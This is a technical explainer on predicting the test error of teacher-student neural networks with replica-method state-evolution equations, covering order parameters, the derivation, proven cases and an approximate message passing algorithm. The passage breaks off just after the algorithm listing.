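# Predicting the test error of neural networks with state-evolution equations, and checking the predictions against gradient-based training

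## Test error, order parameters and the high-dimensional limit

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights until its outputs match a set of examples. Its usefulness depends on its error on other inputs, which for most networks nobody can calculate before training and measuring. State-evolution equations make the calculation possible in a narrow class of cases. They come from statistical physics, which uses a few averages, such as pressure and temperature, in place of the positions of individual molecules. For a network, the averages are taken over the weights, and a small set of coupled equations determines their values and the resulting error on new data. The data must be synthetic, with labels generated by a known function, and the equations are exact only for infinitely many weights.

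### A student and a teacher

Suppose there are $n$ training examples, each an input $x_\mu$ of $d$ numbers with a label $y_\mu$. A network with weights $w$ turns an input $x$ into an output $f_w(x)$. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) picks the weights that minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(w)=\sum_{\mu=1}^{n}\ell\big(y_\mu,f_w(x_\mu)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 .$$

The loss $\ell$ grows as the output gets further from the label. The second term, L2 regularization, penalizes large weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The training error is the minimizer's average error over the $n$ examples, and the test error is its expected error on a new example from the same source. Either error can use a different measure from $\ell$. For example, a classifier is often trained with a smooth loss, but its test error is the fraction of labels it gets wrong.

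Computing the expected error on fresh examples requires knowing the distribution they come from. In the teacher-student setting, the inputs are vectors of $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers, and a fixed function with weights $w_\star$, the teacher, produces the labels. The student is the network being trained, and ERM fits it using only the inputs and labels. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Jean Barbier and colleagues, 2017) considers a student that is also given the form of the teacher and the distribution of its weights. The Bayes-optimal error is the lowest average test error that any method could reach with this extra information and the same data, so it is a lower bound against which to judge ERM.

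### From d weights to two numbers

The simplest student is linear. Let the teacher's output be $z_\star=w_\star\cdot x/\sqrt d$ and the student's $z=w\cdot x/\sqrt d$, where $w$ now stands for the weights after training and the factor $1/\sqrt d$ keeps both outputs of order one. The trained weights depend on the training set in a complicated way, but a fresh input is independent of that set, so for the purpose of averaging over $x$ both weight vectors are constants. Each output is then a sum of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers with fixed coefficients. The pair $(z_\star,z)$ is jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and three numbers determine its distribution completely:

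$$\mathbb{E}[z_\star^2]=\frac{\|w_\star\|^2}{d}=\rho,\qquad \mathbb{E}[z_\star z]=\frac{w_\star\cdot w}{d}=m,\qquad \mathbb{E}[z^2]=\frac{\|w\|^2}{d}=q .$$

Expanding the square gives a test error of $\mathbb{E}[(z_\star-z)^2]=\rho-2m+q$. For a teacher of unit norm, meaning $\rho=1$, it is

$$1-2m+q=(1-m)^2+(q-m^2).$$

Many authors include a factor of one half in front. The rearrangement on the right separates two sources of error. The first term is the student's squared shortfall along the teacher's direction, and the second is the squared length, per dimension, of the student's component orthogonal to the teacher. A student with $m=0.8$ and $q=0.7$ has a test error of 0.10, of which 0.04 comes from the first term and 0.06 from the second.

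Physicists call $m$ and $q$ order parameters, or overlaps. Two linear students with the same $m$ and $q$ have the same test error, even if one has a hundred weights and the other has a million. With Gaussian inputs, the formula is exact at any $d$, without taking a limit.

Other students need other formulas, but the test error still depends only on the overlaps. Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, treat a teacher that outputs the sign of $z_\star$ and a student that outputs the sign of $z$. The student errs on a fraction $\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\big(m/\sqrt{\rho q}\big)$ of fresh inputs. The argument of the arccosine is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors, so the error does not depend on the length of the student's vector. A cosine of 0.9 still means an error of about 14 percent. With $K$ hidden units in the student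 and $M$ in the teacher, $m$ and $q$ become small matrices, with one entry for each pair of units. The appendix of *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019) reduces the average over $d$ dimensions to an average over $K+M$ Gaussian variables, which is possible because inputs enter the error only through their products with the weight vectors.

The same reduction works for attention, the component of a transformer that determines how much each element of a sequence contributes to the output. *Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a layer with several attention heads, each with its own weight vector, whose task is to find the one informative element in a sequence. Here $m$ holds the overlap of each head with each hidden feature of the data, and $q$ holds the overlaps between heads, including each head's overlap with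 itself. With two heads and two features, $m$ and $q$ contain seven distinct numbers, whatever the dimension. The test error no longer has a simple closed form, but it is still an average over a few Gaussian variables.

### Why d and n grow together

A formula for the test error in terms of $m$ and $q$ is of little use for prediction unless $m$ and $q$ can be predicted too. They depend on the dataset, so two students of the same teacher trained on different samples end up with different overlaps.

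The test error can be worked out by hand for a linear student with noiseless labels, squared loss, fewer examples than dimensions, and $\lambda$ shrinking to zero. Infinitely many weight vectors fit all the labels, and the vanishing penalty selects the shortest, which is the projection of $w_\star$ onto the space that the $n$ training inputs span. For $\rho=1$, both $m$ and $q$ then equal the fraction of the teacher's squared length that falls inside this random $n$-dimensional subspace. That fraction averages $n/d$, so the average test error is $1-n/d$. The error varies between datasets with a standard deviation close to $\sqrt{2(n/d)(1-n/d)/d}$. With half as many examples as dimensions, the error is $0.5\pm0.07$ at $d=100$, $0.5\pm0.02$ at $d=1{,}000$ and $0.5\pm0.007$ at $d=10{,}000$.

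The narrowing extends beyond this example. Replacing one training example with another typically changes $m$ and $q$ by an amount of order $1/n$. Because the examples are independent, their effects add up like the steps of a random walk, giving a total fluctuation of order $1/\sqrt n$. This heuristic argument assumes that the minimizer shifts only slightly when one example changes. A non-convex loss can have several separate minima, and a small change in the data might then change which one is lowest. Aubin and colleagues prove that $m$ and $q$ concentrate on fixed values when the loss is convex and the regularization is L2. Catteau and colleagues have no such proof for their non-convex attention layer and rely on an assumption called replica symmetry.

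The same example shows why $n$ has to grow along with $d$. If $n$ stays at 1,000 while $d$ goes to infinity, the error tends to 1, which means the student has learned nothing. If $d$ is fixed at 1,000 instead, the error is exactly zero from the thousandth example on. The limit preserves the whole learning curve only if the ratio $\alpha=n/d$, called the sample complexity, stays fixed as both grow. In this example, the error falls linearly as $1-\alpha$ until it reaches zero at $\alpha=1$, and it stays at zero for larger $\alpha$.

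The relevant quantity is the ratio of examples to adjustable weights. With a fixed number of hidden units or heads, the number of weights is proportional to $d$. In *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025), the width also grows, but more slowly than the input dimension, and the number of examples grows in proportion to the product of width and input dimension. If the width is proportional to $d$ (an "extensive" width), the number of weights is of order $d^2$, and the useful ratio is $\alpha=n/d^2$.

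An asymptotic prediction is a statement about this limit, in which data can still be scarce (for example, $\alpha = 0.1$). For any fixed tolerance, the fraction of datasets on which the measured error differs from the prediction by more than that tolerance goes to zero as $d$ grows. The limit does not determine how large $d$ must be for a given accuracy. *Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron* (2022) uses a subscript $d$ to distinguish overlaps at finite dimension from their limits. Any gap between a finite network and its limit is a finite-size effect. It can be scatter between datasets, as in the projection example, or a systematic offset that remains after averaging over many datasets. In the simulations of Aubin and colleagues at $d=1{,}000$, averaged over 20 datasets, the points lie on the theoretical curves and the error bars are barely visible.

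Solving for $m$ and $q$ requires a third order parameter, the response $V$, which does not appear in the test error. Adding a small constant force on one weight to the training loss moves the minimum, and $V$ is this movement per unit of force, averaged over the weights. With no data, the loss contains only the penalty, and $V=1/\lambda$. Each of the three order parameters has a conjugate, written with a hat, that represents the effect of the data. For a single unit, $V=1/(\lambda+\hat V)$, so $\hat V$ is the stiffness that the training examples add to the penalty.

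| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $d$, $n$ | input dimension, number of training examples |
| $\alpha$ | sample complexity: $n/d$, or $n/d^2$ when the number of weights grows as $d^2$ |
| $\lambda$ | strength of the L2 regularization |
| $m$ | overlap of student and teacher, $w_\star\cdot w/d$ |
| $q$ | overlap of the student with itself, $\lVert w\rVert^2/d$ |
| $V$ | response of the trained weights to a small change in the loss |
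| $\hat m,\hat q,\hat V$ | conjugate parameters |

Notation varies. Many papers in the physics tradition write $R$ and $Q$ for $m$ and $q$, and $N$ for the dimension. *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks* (Cui, 2024), a review of the whole approach, uses $\theta$ for the overlap with the teacher and $m$ for a different quantity.

### Typical case and worst case

Statistical learning theory instead gives upper bounds on the test error. A standard bound uses the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best function in a class can match labels assigned by coin flips. With high probability, for all choices of weights at once, the test error exceeds the training error by at most this complexity plus a term that vanishes as $n$ grows. The bound holds for any labelling rule.

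Abbara, Aubin and colleagues (2019), in *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses*, compare the bound with the exact error of a student that learns from a teacher. Their main example is the perceptron, a single unit that outputs a sign. On Gaussian inputs a perceptron can fit random labels as long as $n<2d$. Below $\alpha=2$ the complexity is therefore 1 and the bound allows any error, although a student with a real teacher is already learning. For large $\alpha$ the bound falls as $\alpha^{-1/2}$. Aubin and colleagues calculate that the max-margin classifier, which separates the two classes with the widest possible gap, has an error of about $0.500/\alpha$, close to the Bayes-optimal $0.4417/\alpha$. Ridge regression on the same labels has an error of about $0.2405/\sqrt\alpha$. At $\alpha=100$ these formulas give 0.5 percent for max-margin and 2.4 percent for ridge. Both methods choose from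 the same class of functions, so a bound on the class is the same for both. A bound that takes the margin into account is even worse in this setting and grows with $\alpha$.

The uniform bound is still correct. Earlier replica calculations cited by Aubin and colleagues indicate that some weight vectors have errors of order $\alpha^{-1/2}$, so a guarantee for all weight vectors cannot be tighter. The exact prediction is less general. It gives the typical error, including constants, for one distribution of inputs and one kind of teacher, and guarantees nothing for other settings. But it can show features that a smooth bound misses, such as sudden jumps to perfect generalization. In Cui's account, these jumps were the original argument for typical-case theories. Modern networks have strengthened that argument, since worst-case guarantees often fail to explain the behaviour of models with far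 more weights than they seem to need, as Huang and Deng (2026) note in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*.

### From the perceptron to attention

Elizabeth Gardner started this line of work in 1987 and 1988 by calculating that a perceptron with $N$ inputs can store up to $2N$ random patterns, as Marc Mézard recounts in *The space of interactions in neural networks* (1989). Lecture slides by Krzakala (2019) trace the teacher-student setting to Carnevali and Patarnello in 1987 and to two papers of 1989, one by Tishby, Levin and Solla and one by Gardner and Bernard Derrida. In the early 1990s Schwarze and Hertz studied committee machines, two-layer networks whose output is the majority vote of the hidden units, and found transitions in $\alpha$ at which interchangeable units begin to specialize. A second tradition came from signal processing, where Donoho, Maleki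 and Montanari introduced approximate message passing (AMP), an iterative algorithm for high-dimensional estimation, in 2009. The recursion that tracks AMP, state evolution, has the same fixed points as the physicists' equations. For decades nearly all of this work concerned perceptrons and multi-layer networks built from them. Cui and Zdeborová extended it to denoising autoencoders in 2023, and Cui, Behrens, Krzakala and Zdeborová extended it to attention in 2024. The multi-head layer of Catteau and colleagues is among the latest additions.

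Every prediction of this kind raises the questions of whether the equations are right in the limit and whether they hold for a network of finite size, trained the way practitioners train networks. The equations have been proved for convex losses with L2 regularization, but for most networks of interest they rest on a non-rigorous derivation, the replica method, and an assumption about the structure of the minima. They describe minima of the training loss, and Adam, the adaptive form of gradient descent that is standard in deep learning, may stop somewhere else. The simulations above do not settle the second question. Aubin and colleagues used the default solvers of the scikit-learn library on convex problems. Catteau and colleagues trained their attention layer at dimensions from 2,000 to 6,000 with L-BFGS, which uses the whole dataset at every step and estimates the curvature. Equations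 that are exact in the limit could still mispredict an Adam run at $d=500$, and close agreement at $d=500$ would not prove that the equations are exact.

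## Deriving the equations with the replica method

The minimizer of the training loss depends on every example in the dataset, and for most losses it has no formula. The replica method instead computes the minimum loss averaged over datasets, and also gives the order parameters. Physicists invented it in the 1970s to study disordered materials such as spin glasses, which are magnets whose atoms interact with random strengths. For a neural network, the randomness comes from the training set.

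The calculation below is for a student with a single unit, whose output is $z=w\cdot x/\sqrt d$. The loss $\ell(y,z)$ is arbitrary, the regularization is L2, and the label $y$ depends on the input only through the teacher's output $z_\star$, possibly with noise. Aubin and colleagues give the full calculation for this student, and Cui gives it for a much larger family of networks.

### From a minimum to an average logarithm

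In statistical physics, a system at temperature $T$ occupies a state of energy $E$ with probability proportional to $e^{-E/T}$, the Gibbs distribution. With the training loss as the energy and $\beta=1/T$,

$$P_\beta(w)=\frac{e^{-\beta\mathcal L(w)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\int dw\,e^{-\beta\mathcal L(w)} .$$

As the temperature falls to zero, this distribution concentrates on the minimizer. The normalizing constant $Z$ then contains the value of the minimum, because $-\frac1\beta\ln Z$ tends to $\min_w\mathcal L(w)$. The quantity to compute is therefore the zero-temperature free energy per dimension,

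$$f=-\lim_{\beta\to\infty}\lim_{d\to\infty}\frac{1}{\beta d}\,\mathbb E\ln Z ,$$

where the expectation is over datasets. The advantage of this step is that an integral is easier to manipulate than a minimization. It has a small cost in rigour. A trained student is at zero temperature at every finite $d$, whereas the calculation takes $d$ to infinity first and assumes that the order does not matter.

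The average of a logarithm is still hard. Averaging $Z$ itself would be easier, but a few rare datasets with an unusually large $Z$ would dominate the result. The replica method uses the identity

$$\mathbb E\ln Z=\lim_{s\to0}\frac{\mathbb E[Z^s]-1}{s},$$

which follows from expanding $Z^s=1+s\ln Z+\dots$ for small $s$. When $s$ is a whole number, $Z^s$ is an integral over $s$ students, the copies or replicas, which all have the same training set. The average over datasets can now move inside the integral. Since the examples are independent, it splits into $n$ identical factors:

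$$\mathbb E[Z^s]=\int\prod_{a=1}^{s}dw^a\;e^{-\frac{\beta\lambda}{2}\sum_a\|w^a\|^2}\Big(\mathbb E_{x,y}\,e^{-\beta\sum_a\ell(y,z^a)}\Big)^{n}.$$

The least secure step in the derivation is the extrapolation to $s\to0$. The identity requires $s$ close to zero, but the factorization requires a whole number of copies, so the method derives a formula for $s=1,2,3,\dots$ and then takes its limit as $s\to0$. Values at whole numbers do not determine a function between them. For example, adding $\sin(\pi s)$ leaves the value at every whole number unchanged but changes the slope at zero, which is the quantity of interest. Aubin and colleagues point out that the calculation also exchanges the limits $s\to0$ and $d\to\infty$ without justification.

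### Averaging over the data

As with a single student, the outputs $z_\star,z^1,\dots,z^s$ are jointly Gaussian for fixed weight vectors, and their covariances are $\rho$ and the overlaps $w_\star\cdot w^a/d$ and $w^a\cdot w^b/d$. The average over $d$ input components therefore reduces to an average over $s+1$ numbers. The copies are independent for any given dataset, but averaging over the dataset they share couples them by making the integrand depend on their overlaps with one another.

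The next step is to group the weight configurations by their overlaps, which requires the volume of all configurations with given overlaps. Delta functions hold the overlaps at prescribed values, and writing each delta function as a Fourier integral introduces one new variable per overlap. These variables are the conjugate parameters. They act like Lagrange multipliers: once they have fixed values, the $d$ coordinates of the weight vectors decouple, and the integral over all weights is a product of $d$ small integrals. Both the volume and the data factor are exponential in $d$, so that

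$$\mathbb E[Z^s]=\int dQ\,d\hat Q\;e^{d\,\Phi_s(Q,\hat Q)},$$

where $Q$ stands for all the overlaps and $\hat Q$ for their conjugates. For large $d$, the neighbourhood of a stationary point of $\Phi_s$ dominates the integral, as in Laplace's method. An integral over $sd$ weights has turned into a search for a stationary point in $s(s+3)/2$ overlaps and as many conjugates. For a fixed whole number $s$, this step is standard mathematics.

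### Replica symmetry and the two limits

With $s=3$ there are nine overlaps, and with $s=0.1$ it is not clear what an overlap between copies would mean. Taking $s$ to zero requires a guess about the form of the stationary point. The simplest guess is replica symmetry, in which all copies are equivalent:

$$\frac{w_\star\cdot w^a}{d}=m,\qquad \frac{w^a\cdot w^a}{d}=r,\qquad \frac{w^a\cdot w^b}{d}=q\quad(a\neq b).$$

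Permuting the copies leaves the integral for $\mathbb E[Z^s]$ unchanged, but its solutions need not be symmetric. If the loss has one minimum, all copies gather around it and every pair has the same overlap. This assumption of equal overlaps can fail when the loss has many separated minima, because two copies in the same minimum overlap more than two copies in different ones. A later section covers that case.

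Replica symmetry allows a simple representation of the outputs. Each copy's output is $z^a=\omega+\sqrt{r-q}\,\eta^a$, where the $\eta^a$ are independent standard Gaussian numbers and $\omega$ is common to all copies. The shared part $\omega$ has variance $q$ and covariance $m$ with $z_\star$. The average for one training example becomes

$$\mathbb E_{y,\omega}\Big[\Big(\mathbb E_\eta\,e^{-\beta\,\ell(y,\;\omega+\sqrt{r-q}\,\eta)}\Big)^{s}\Big].$$

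The number of copies $s$ now appears only as an exponent, so we can let it go to zero. To first order in $s$, the logarithm of this expression is $s$ times the average of $\ln\mathbb E_\eta[\dots]$, which no longer involves the copies.

It remains to lower the temperature. The copies then collapse onto the minimizer, and the difference between a copy's overlap with itself and its overlap with another copy shrinks as $r-q=V/\beta$. The coefficient $V$ is the response from the previous section, because in a Gibbs distribution the size of thermal fluctuations is the response to a force divided by $\beta$. With $z=\omega+\sqrt{V/\beta}\,\eta$, the average over $\eta$ is proportional to

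$$\int dz\;e^{-\beta\left[\ell(y,z)+\frac{(z-\omega)^2}{2V}\right]},$$

and for large $\beta$ only the smallest value of the bracket matters. The conjugates also scale with $\beta$, $\hat m$ and $\hat V$ in proportion to it and $\hat q$ in proportion to its square. After removing these powers, the free energy is

$$f=\operatorname{extr}\left\{m\hat m+\frac{V\hat q-q\hat V}{2}-\frac{\rho\,\hat m^2+\hat q}{2(\lambda+\hat V)}+\alpha\,\mathbb E\,\mathcal M_V(y,\omega)\right\}.$$

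Here "extr" means the value at a stationary point in all six variables. The first terms pair each order parameter with its conjugate, the fraction comes from the integral over the weights, and the last term comes from the data. The method uses a stationary point rather than a maximum because the number of pairs of distinct copies, $s(s-1)/2$, is negative for $s$ between 0 and 1, which turns some maxima into minima. If there are several stationary points, the derivation does not prove which one describes the trained student.

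### The Moreau envelope

The data term of the free energy contains the Moreau envelope of the loss,

$$\mathcal M_V(y,\omega)=\min_z\left\{\ell(y,z)+\frac{(z-\omega)^2}{2V}\right\}.$$

The minimizing $z$ is the proximal map $\mathcal P_V(y,\omega)$. This one-variable problem represents the effect of a single training example on all $d$ weights.

Suppose we remove one example from the training set, retrain the student, and let $\omega$ be its output on the missing example. The student was not trained on this example, so $\omega$ and $z_\star$ have the same joint distribution as on a test input. When we put the example back, training can reduce the loss on it by moving the output from $\omega$ to some other value $z$, but this also changes the losses on the other examples and the penalty on the weights. To leading order, the sum of those losses and the penalty rises by $(z-\omega)^2/2V$. The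 larger $V$ is, the less this sum rises when the student's output changes to fit one more example.

For the squared loss $\frac12(y-z)^2$, the proximal map is $(\omega+Vy)/(1+V)$. Training on the example divides its residual by $1+V$, and the envelope is $\frac{(y-\omega)^2}{2(1+V)}$. The hinge loss $\max(0,1-yz)$, used in support vector machines with labels $\pm1$, also has an explicit map. It moves the output towards the correct side by at most $V$ and stops at the margin, $yz=1$. With $V=0.5$ and $y=1$, an output of 0.2 moves to 0.7, an output of 0.8 moves to 1, and an output of 1.3 does not move. In the first case, the original loss is 0.8 and the envelope is 0.55, the sum of a remaining loss of 0.3 and a displacement penalty of 0.25. The logistic loss has no explicit map, but the scalar equation for its proximal map, $z=\omega-V\,\partial_z\ell(y,z)$, is easy to solve numerically.

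### The six equations

Let $g=(\mathcal P_V(y,\omega)-\omega)/V$. This is the force with which a training example pulls on the student's output. Setting the derivatives of the free energy with respect to $m$, $q$ and $V$ to zero gives the conjugates:

$$\hat m=\alpha\,\mathbb E\left[\frac{z_\star-(m/q)\,\omega}{\rho-m^2/q}\;g\right],\qquad \hat q=\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[g^2\big],\qquad \hat V=-\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[\partial_\omega g\big].$$

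Setting the derivatives with respect to the conjugates to zero gives the order parameters:

$$m=\frac{\rho\,\hat m}{\lambda+\hat V},\qquad q=\frac{\rho\,\hat m^2+\hat q}{(\lambda+\hat V)^2},\qquad V=\frac{1}{\lambda+\hat V}.$$

The second group has a simple interpretation. Each trained weight behaves statistically as if it minimized a one-variable energy of its own,

$$\frac{\lambda+\hat V}{2}\,w^2-\big(\hat m\,w_\star+\sqrt{\hat q}\,\xi\big)\,w ,$$

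where $w_\star$ is the corresponding teacher weight and $\xi$ is a standard Gaussian number. The data pull the weight towards the teacher with strength $\hat m$, add noise of variance $\hat q$ because the dataset is finite, and stiffen the weight by $\hat V$. The minimum is at $w=V(\hat m\,w_\star+\sqrt{\hat q}\,\xi)$. Averaging $w_\star w$ and $w^2$ over the coordinates reproduces the formulas for $m$ and $q$. The student's squared length per dimension orthogonal to the teacher, $q-m^2/\rho$, equals $V^2\hat q$, so that component is pure noise from the finite sample.

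In this form, the equations depend on the teacher's weights only through $\rho$. Aubin and colleagues note, with some surprise, that Gaussian teacher weights and teacher weights that are all $\pm1$ therefore give the same performance under L2 regularization. This is special to the L2 penalty. With the L1 penalty $\lambda|w|$, a weight whose pull is weaker than $\lambda$ stays at exactly zero, and the result depends on how the teacher's weights are distributed.

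The loss enters the equations only through the force $g$. Given the distribution of teachers, Aubin and colleagues use this fact to construct a loss and a regularizer for which the student's equations coincide with those of the Bayes-optimal estimator. They show that ERM with this pair attains the Bayes-optimal error. For a teacher that outputs a sign, this barely improves on logistic regression, which already comes within about $10^{-5}$ of that error with the best $\lambda$.

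The same calculation gives the Bayes-optimal error when the posterior distribution of the teacher given the data replaces the Gibbs distribution. A copy drawn from the posterior is statistically indistinguishable from the teacher, so two copies overlap as much as a copy and the teacher do. Therefore $q=m$ and $\hat q=\hat m$, and only two equations remain. Barbier and colleagues proved the Bayes-optimal result.

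To solve the six equations, we guess $m$, $q$ and $V$, compute the conjugates, use them to update $m$, $q$ and $V$, and repeat until the values stop changing. For the squared loss, the expectations have closed forms, and the solution with noiseless labels, $\alpha<1$ and $\lambda\to0$ is $m=q=\alpha$, which agrees with the projection argument in the previous section.

### Training loss and free energy

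The trained weights depend on the training inputs, so the student's output on a training input is $\mathcal P_V(y,\omega)$ rather than $\omega$, its output on a fresh input. The average loss on the training examples is therefore $\mathbb E\,\ell\big(y,\mathcal P_V(y,\omega)\big)$, which depends on $V$ as well as on the overlaps. In the projection example, $V$ diverges as $\lambda\to0$, so the proximal map moves every output to its label and the training error is zero.

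Adding the penalty gives the full regularized loss per dimension,

$$\frac1d\min_w\mathcal L(w)\;\longrightarrow\;\alpha\,\mathbb E\,\ell\big(y,\mathcal P_V(y,\omega)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,q .$$

This equals $f$ because a free energy is the average energy minus temperature times entropy, and the entropy term vanishes at zero temperature. The formulas give the same result. The Moreau envelope exceeds the loss at the proximal point by the displacement penalty, which contributes $V\hat q/2$ after averaging and multiplying by $\alpha$. At the fixed point, the other terms of $f$ add up to $\lambda q/2-V\hat q/2$, so the two $V\hat q/2$ terms cancel. Cui works through the same cancellation for networks with several units.

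The equality is useful in experiments because it gives a second prediction from the same solution. If a training run ends with a loss above $f$ by more than finite-size effects can explain, it has not reached the minimum that the equations describe.

### When the overlaps become matrices

The derivation does not require the student to have a single output. With $K$ units in the student and $M$ in the teacher, $V$ is a $K\times K$ matrix like $q$, and $\omega$ is a vector of $K$ numbers. The envelope becomes a minimization over $K$ numbers,

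$$\mathcal M_V(y,\omega)=\min_{z\in\mathbb R^K}\left\{\ell(y,z)+\tfrac12(z-\omega)^\top V^{-1}(z-\omega)\right\},$$

and the equations for the weights keep their form with matrix products in place of ordinary ones:

$$V=(\lambda I+\hat V)^{-1},\qquad m=V\hat m\,\rho,\qquad q=V\big(\hat m\,\rho\,\hat m^\top+\hat q\big)V .$$

Here $\rho$ contains the overlaps among the teacher's units. The off-diagonal entries of $V$ measure how much a force on one unit's weights moves the weights of another.

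Cui takes the generalization further with the sequence multi-index model. Each example is a sequence of $L$ vectors, called tokens, and each token comes from a mixture of Gaussian clusters. The loss can be any function of the products of the tokens with the student's and teacher's weight vectors. It can also depend on the overlaps among the student's own weight vectors and on the clusters from which the tokens came. The numbers $L$, $K$ and $M$ stay fixed while $n$ and $d$ go to infinity together. Several architectures that look quite different fit this description:

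- A multi-class perceptron is the case $L=1$. The student has one output per class, the correct class is the one with the largest teacher output, and the usual loss is the cross-entropy.
- A denoising autoencoder reconstructs a clean vector from a noisy copy. Cui treats the clean vector and the noise as two tokens. The network also has a skip connection, which adds a multiple $b$ of the noisy input to the output. The largest terms in the squared reconstruction error involve only $b$, and they set it to the signal's share of the total variance. The remaining terms contain the overlaps among the decoder's weights, which is why the general loss must be allowed to depend on them.
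- For an attention layer, the student's weight vectors are the queries and keys, whose products with the tokens determine how strongly the tokens attend to one another. The layer's output has $d$ components per token, so at first sight the squared error seems too large to fit the model. But in high dimension different tokens are nearly orthogonal, and the error reduces to a comparison between two $L\times L$ attention matrices.

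The same method works for more complex data, but with more order parameters. If a cluster has a non-zero mean, the overlap of the student's weights with that mean is also an order parameter. If clusters have different covariances, each has its own $m$, $q$ and $V$. Under replica symmetry, Cui counts eight order parameters for each cluster of each token, including conjugates, plus two for the overlaps that appear directly in the loss. Each of these parameters can be a matrix.

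The amount of computation grows faster than this count. The expectations run over $L(K+M)$ Gaussian variables, and every evaluation of the integrand requires a minimization over $LK$ numbers. For an attention layer with two tokens, one query vector and one key vector, and a teacher with a single weight vector, this already means a six-dimensional integral with a four-dimensional minimization inside it. If the width grew in proportion to $d$, the number of overlaps would grow as $d^2$ and Laplace's method would no longer apply in this form, so very wide networks need a different calculation.

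### Which formulas have proofs

For a convex loss with L2 regularization, Aubin and colleagues prove the result by a route that involves no copies at all. They rewrite training as a minimization over the weights combined with a maximization over one auxiliary variable per example. The random data matrix then appears only in a product with the two sets of variables. An inequality due to the mathematician Yehoram Gordon relates this problem to a simpler one in which two random vectors take the place of the random matrix. If the optimal value of the simpler problem concentrates on some number as $d$ grows, the optimal value of the original problem concentrates on the same number. In the notation used here, the simpler problem reduces to

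$$\min_{m,q}\;\sup_{V>0}\left\{\frac{\lambda q}{2}-\frac{q-m^2/\rho}{2V}+\alpha\,\mathbb E\,\mathcal M_V(y,\omega)\right\}.$$

Using the second group of equations to eliminate the conjugates from the replica free energy gives exactly this expression. The proof does not rely on the continuation in $s$ or on replica symmetry. It also identifies the correct stationary point, because the outer minimum is unique for $\lambda>0$.

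The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs and Gaussian teacher weights. Aubin and colleagues expect the six equations to hold for other convex regularizers that act on each weight separately, but they do not prove it. *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (2021) treats a student that receives features correlated with the teacher's inputs instead of the inputs. In this setting too, the scalar equations from the proof translate term by term into the replica equations.

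Without convexity, Gordon's inequality provides only a lower bound on the minimum. In *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions*, Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues (2025) show that for single-unit students some weight vector attains this bound. They construct the vector by running approximate message passing, described in the next section, from a mixture of the teacher's weights and random noise. The scalar solution determines the proportions of the mixture. This establishes the value of the minimum, but the teacher's weights are unknown in practice, so the argument doesn't show whether any practical algorithm can reach it.

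Their theorem has three main conditions. The loss and the penalty must grow enough to keep the minimizer from escaping to infinity, unless the problem bounds the norm of the weights. The proximal maps must be Lipschitz continuous, which rules out a jump in the fitted output after a tiny change in $\omega$. Finally, the solution must satisfy a stability requirement that physicists call the replicon condition. For L2 regularization it is

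$$\alpha\,\mathbb E\Big[\big(1-\partial_\omega\mathcal P_V(y,\omega)\big)^2\Big]<1 .$$

A convex loss always satisfies this condition. The derivative of the proximal map then lies between 0 and 1, so $(1-\partial_\omega\mathcal P_V)^2$ is no larger than $1-\partial_\omega\mathcal P_V$, and the equations for $V$ and $\hat V$ imply that $\alpha\,\mathbb E[1-\partial_\omega\mathcal P_V]=1-\lambda V$. Where a non-convex loss curves downwards, the derivative exceeds 1 and can become large enough to violate the condition. After solving the six equations, one can check the condition by computing one more average. Physicists had already conjectured that the replica-symmetric formulas hold if and only if this condition does.

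Under these conditions, the minimum training loss per dimension converges to the replica value. If a further differentiability requirement holds, the overlaps of the global minimizers also converge to their replica values. Vilucchio and colleagues apply the theorem to regression with outliers, for which statisticians have long used non-convex losses. Tukey's loss is flat beyond a certain error, so extreme outliers contribute no gradient to the fit. Vilucchio and colleagues add a small cubic term to this loss far from zero to meet the growth condition. In their example with contaminated labels and tuned parameters, Tukey's loss has a lower predicted estimation error than the squared, Huber and Cauchy losses, and simulations at finite dimension agree closely with the predictions.

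A second application shows that a global minimizer can differ from the result of training. With a Huber loss and a slightly negative $\lambda$, the objective decreases without bound as the weights grow, but it can still have a local minimum at finite norm. The main theorem does not apply directly, so Vilucchio and colleagues compute the lowest loss at each fixed norm. This curve has a local minimum, then rises to a barrier, then falls without bound. In their simulations at $d=1{,}000$, gradient descent converged to the local minimum when it started from a norm below the barrier and diverged when it started from a larger one.

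The theorem for non-convex losses covers students with a single unit. In Cui's larger family, replica symmetry is correct for convex problems such as the multi-class perceptron with cross-entropy loss. For autoencoders and attention layers it remains an assumption, but the resulting predictions agree well with numerical experiments in most of the settings Cui reviews.

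## Message passing and what state evolution tracks

The replica method describes the minimizer of the training loss but gives no procedure for finding it. Approximate message passing (AMP) is an algorithm that can run on an actual dataset, and it leads to the same six equations. In high dimension, its order parameters follow a simple recursion called state evolution. If AMP reaches a fixed point, the gradient of the training loss is zero there, so the equations can also describe a student trained with a different algorithm, such as Adam.

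### The algorithm

AMP is derived from belief propagation, an iterative method for estimating the probabilities of many interacting variables. For a student network, belief propagation passes messages between every weight and every training example. The message from a weight to an example is an estimate of that weight based on all the other examples. This takes about $nd$ messages in each direction, which is of order $d^2$. AMP instead keeps one estimate per weight and one output per example, and adds a correction for the differences between the messages these replace.

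Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2009), in *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing*, derived AMP for the recovery of a sparse vector from fewer linear measurements than unknowns. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2024) credits the generalized version (GAMP), which allows nonlinear and noisy measurements, to Rangan in 2011. For a student with a single unit and an L2 penalty, the algorithm in Cui's review simplifies to the following:

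```
start with w = 0, V = 1, and g_μ = 0 for every example μ
repeat
   1.  ω_μ ← x_μ·w/√d − V g_μ              for every μ
   2.  g_μ ← (P_V(y_μ, ω_μ) − ω_μ) / V     for every μ
   3.  V̂   ← −(1/d) Σ_μ ∂g_μ/∂ω_μ
   4.  b   ← (1/√d) Σ_μ g_μ x_μ + V̂ w
   5.  w   ← b / (λ + V̂)
   6.  V   ← 1 / (λ + V̂)
until w stops changing
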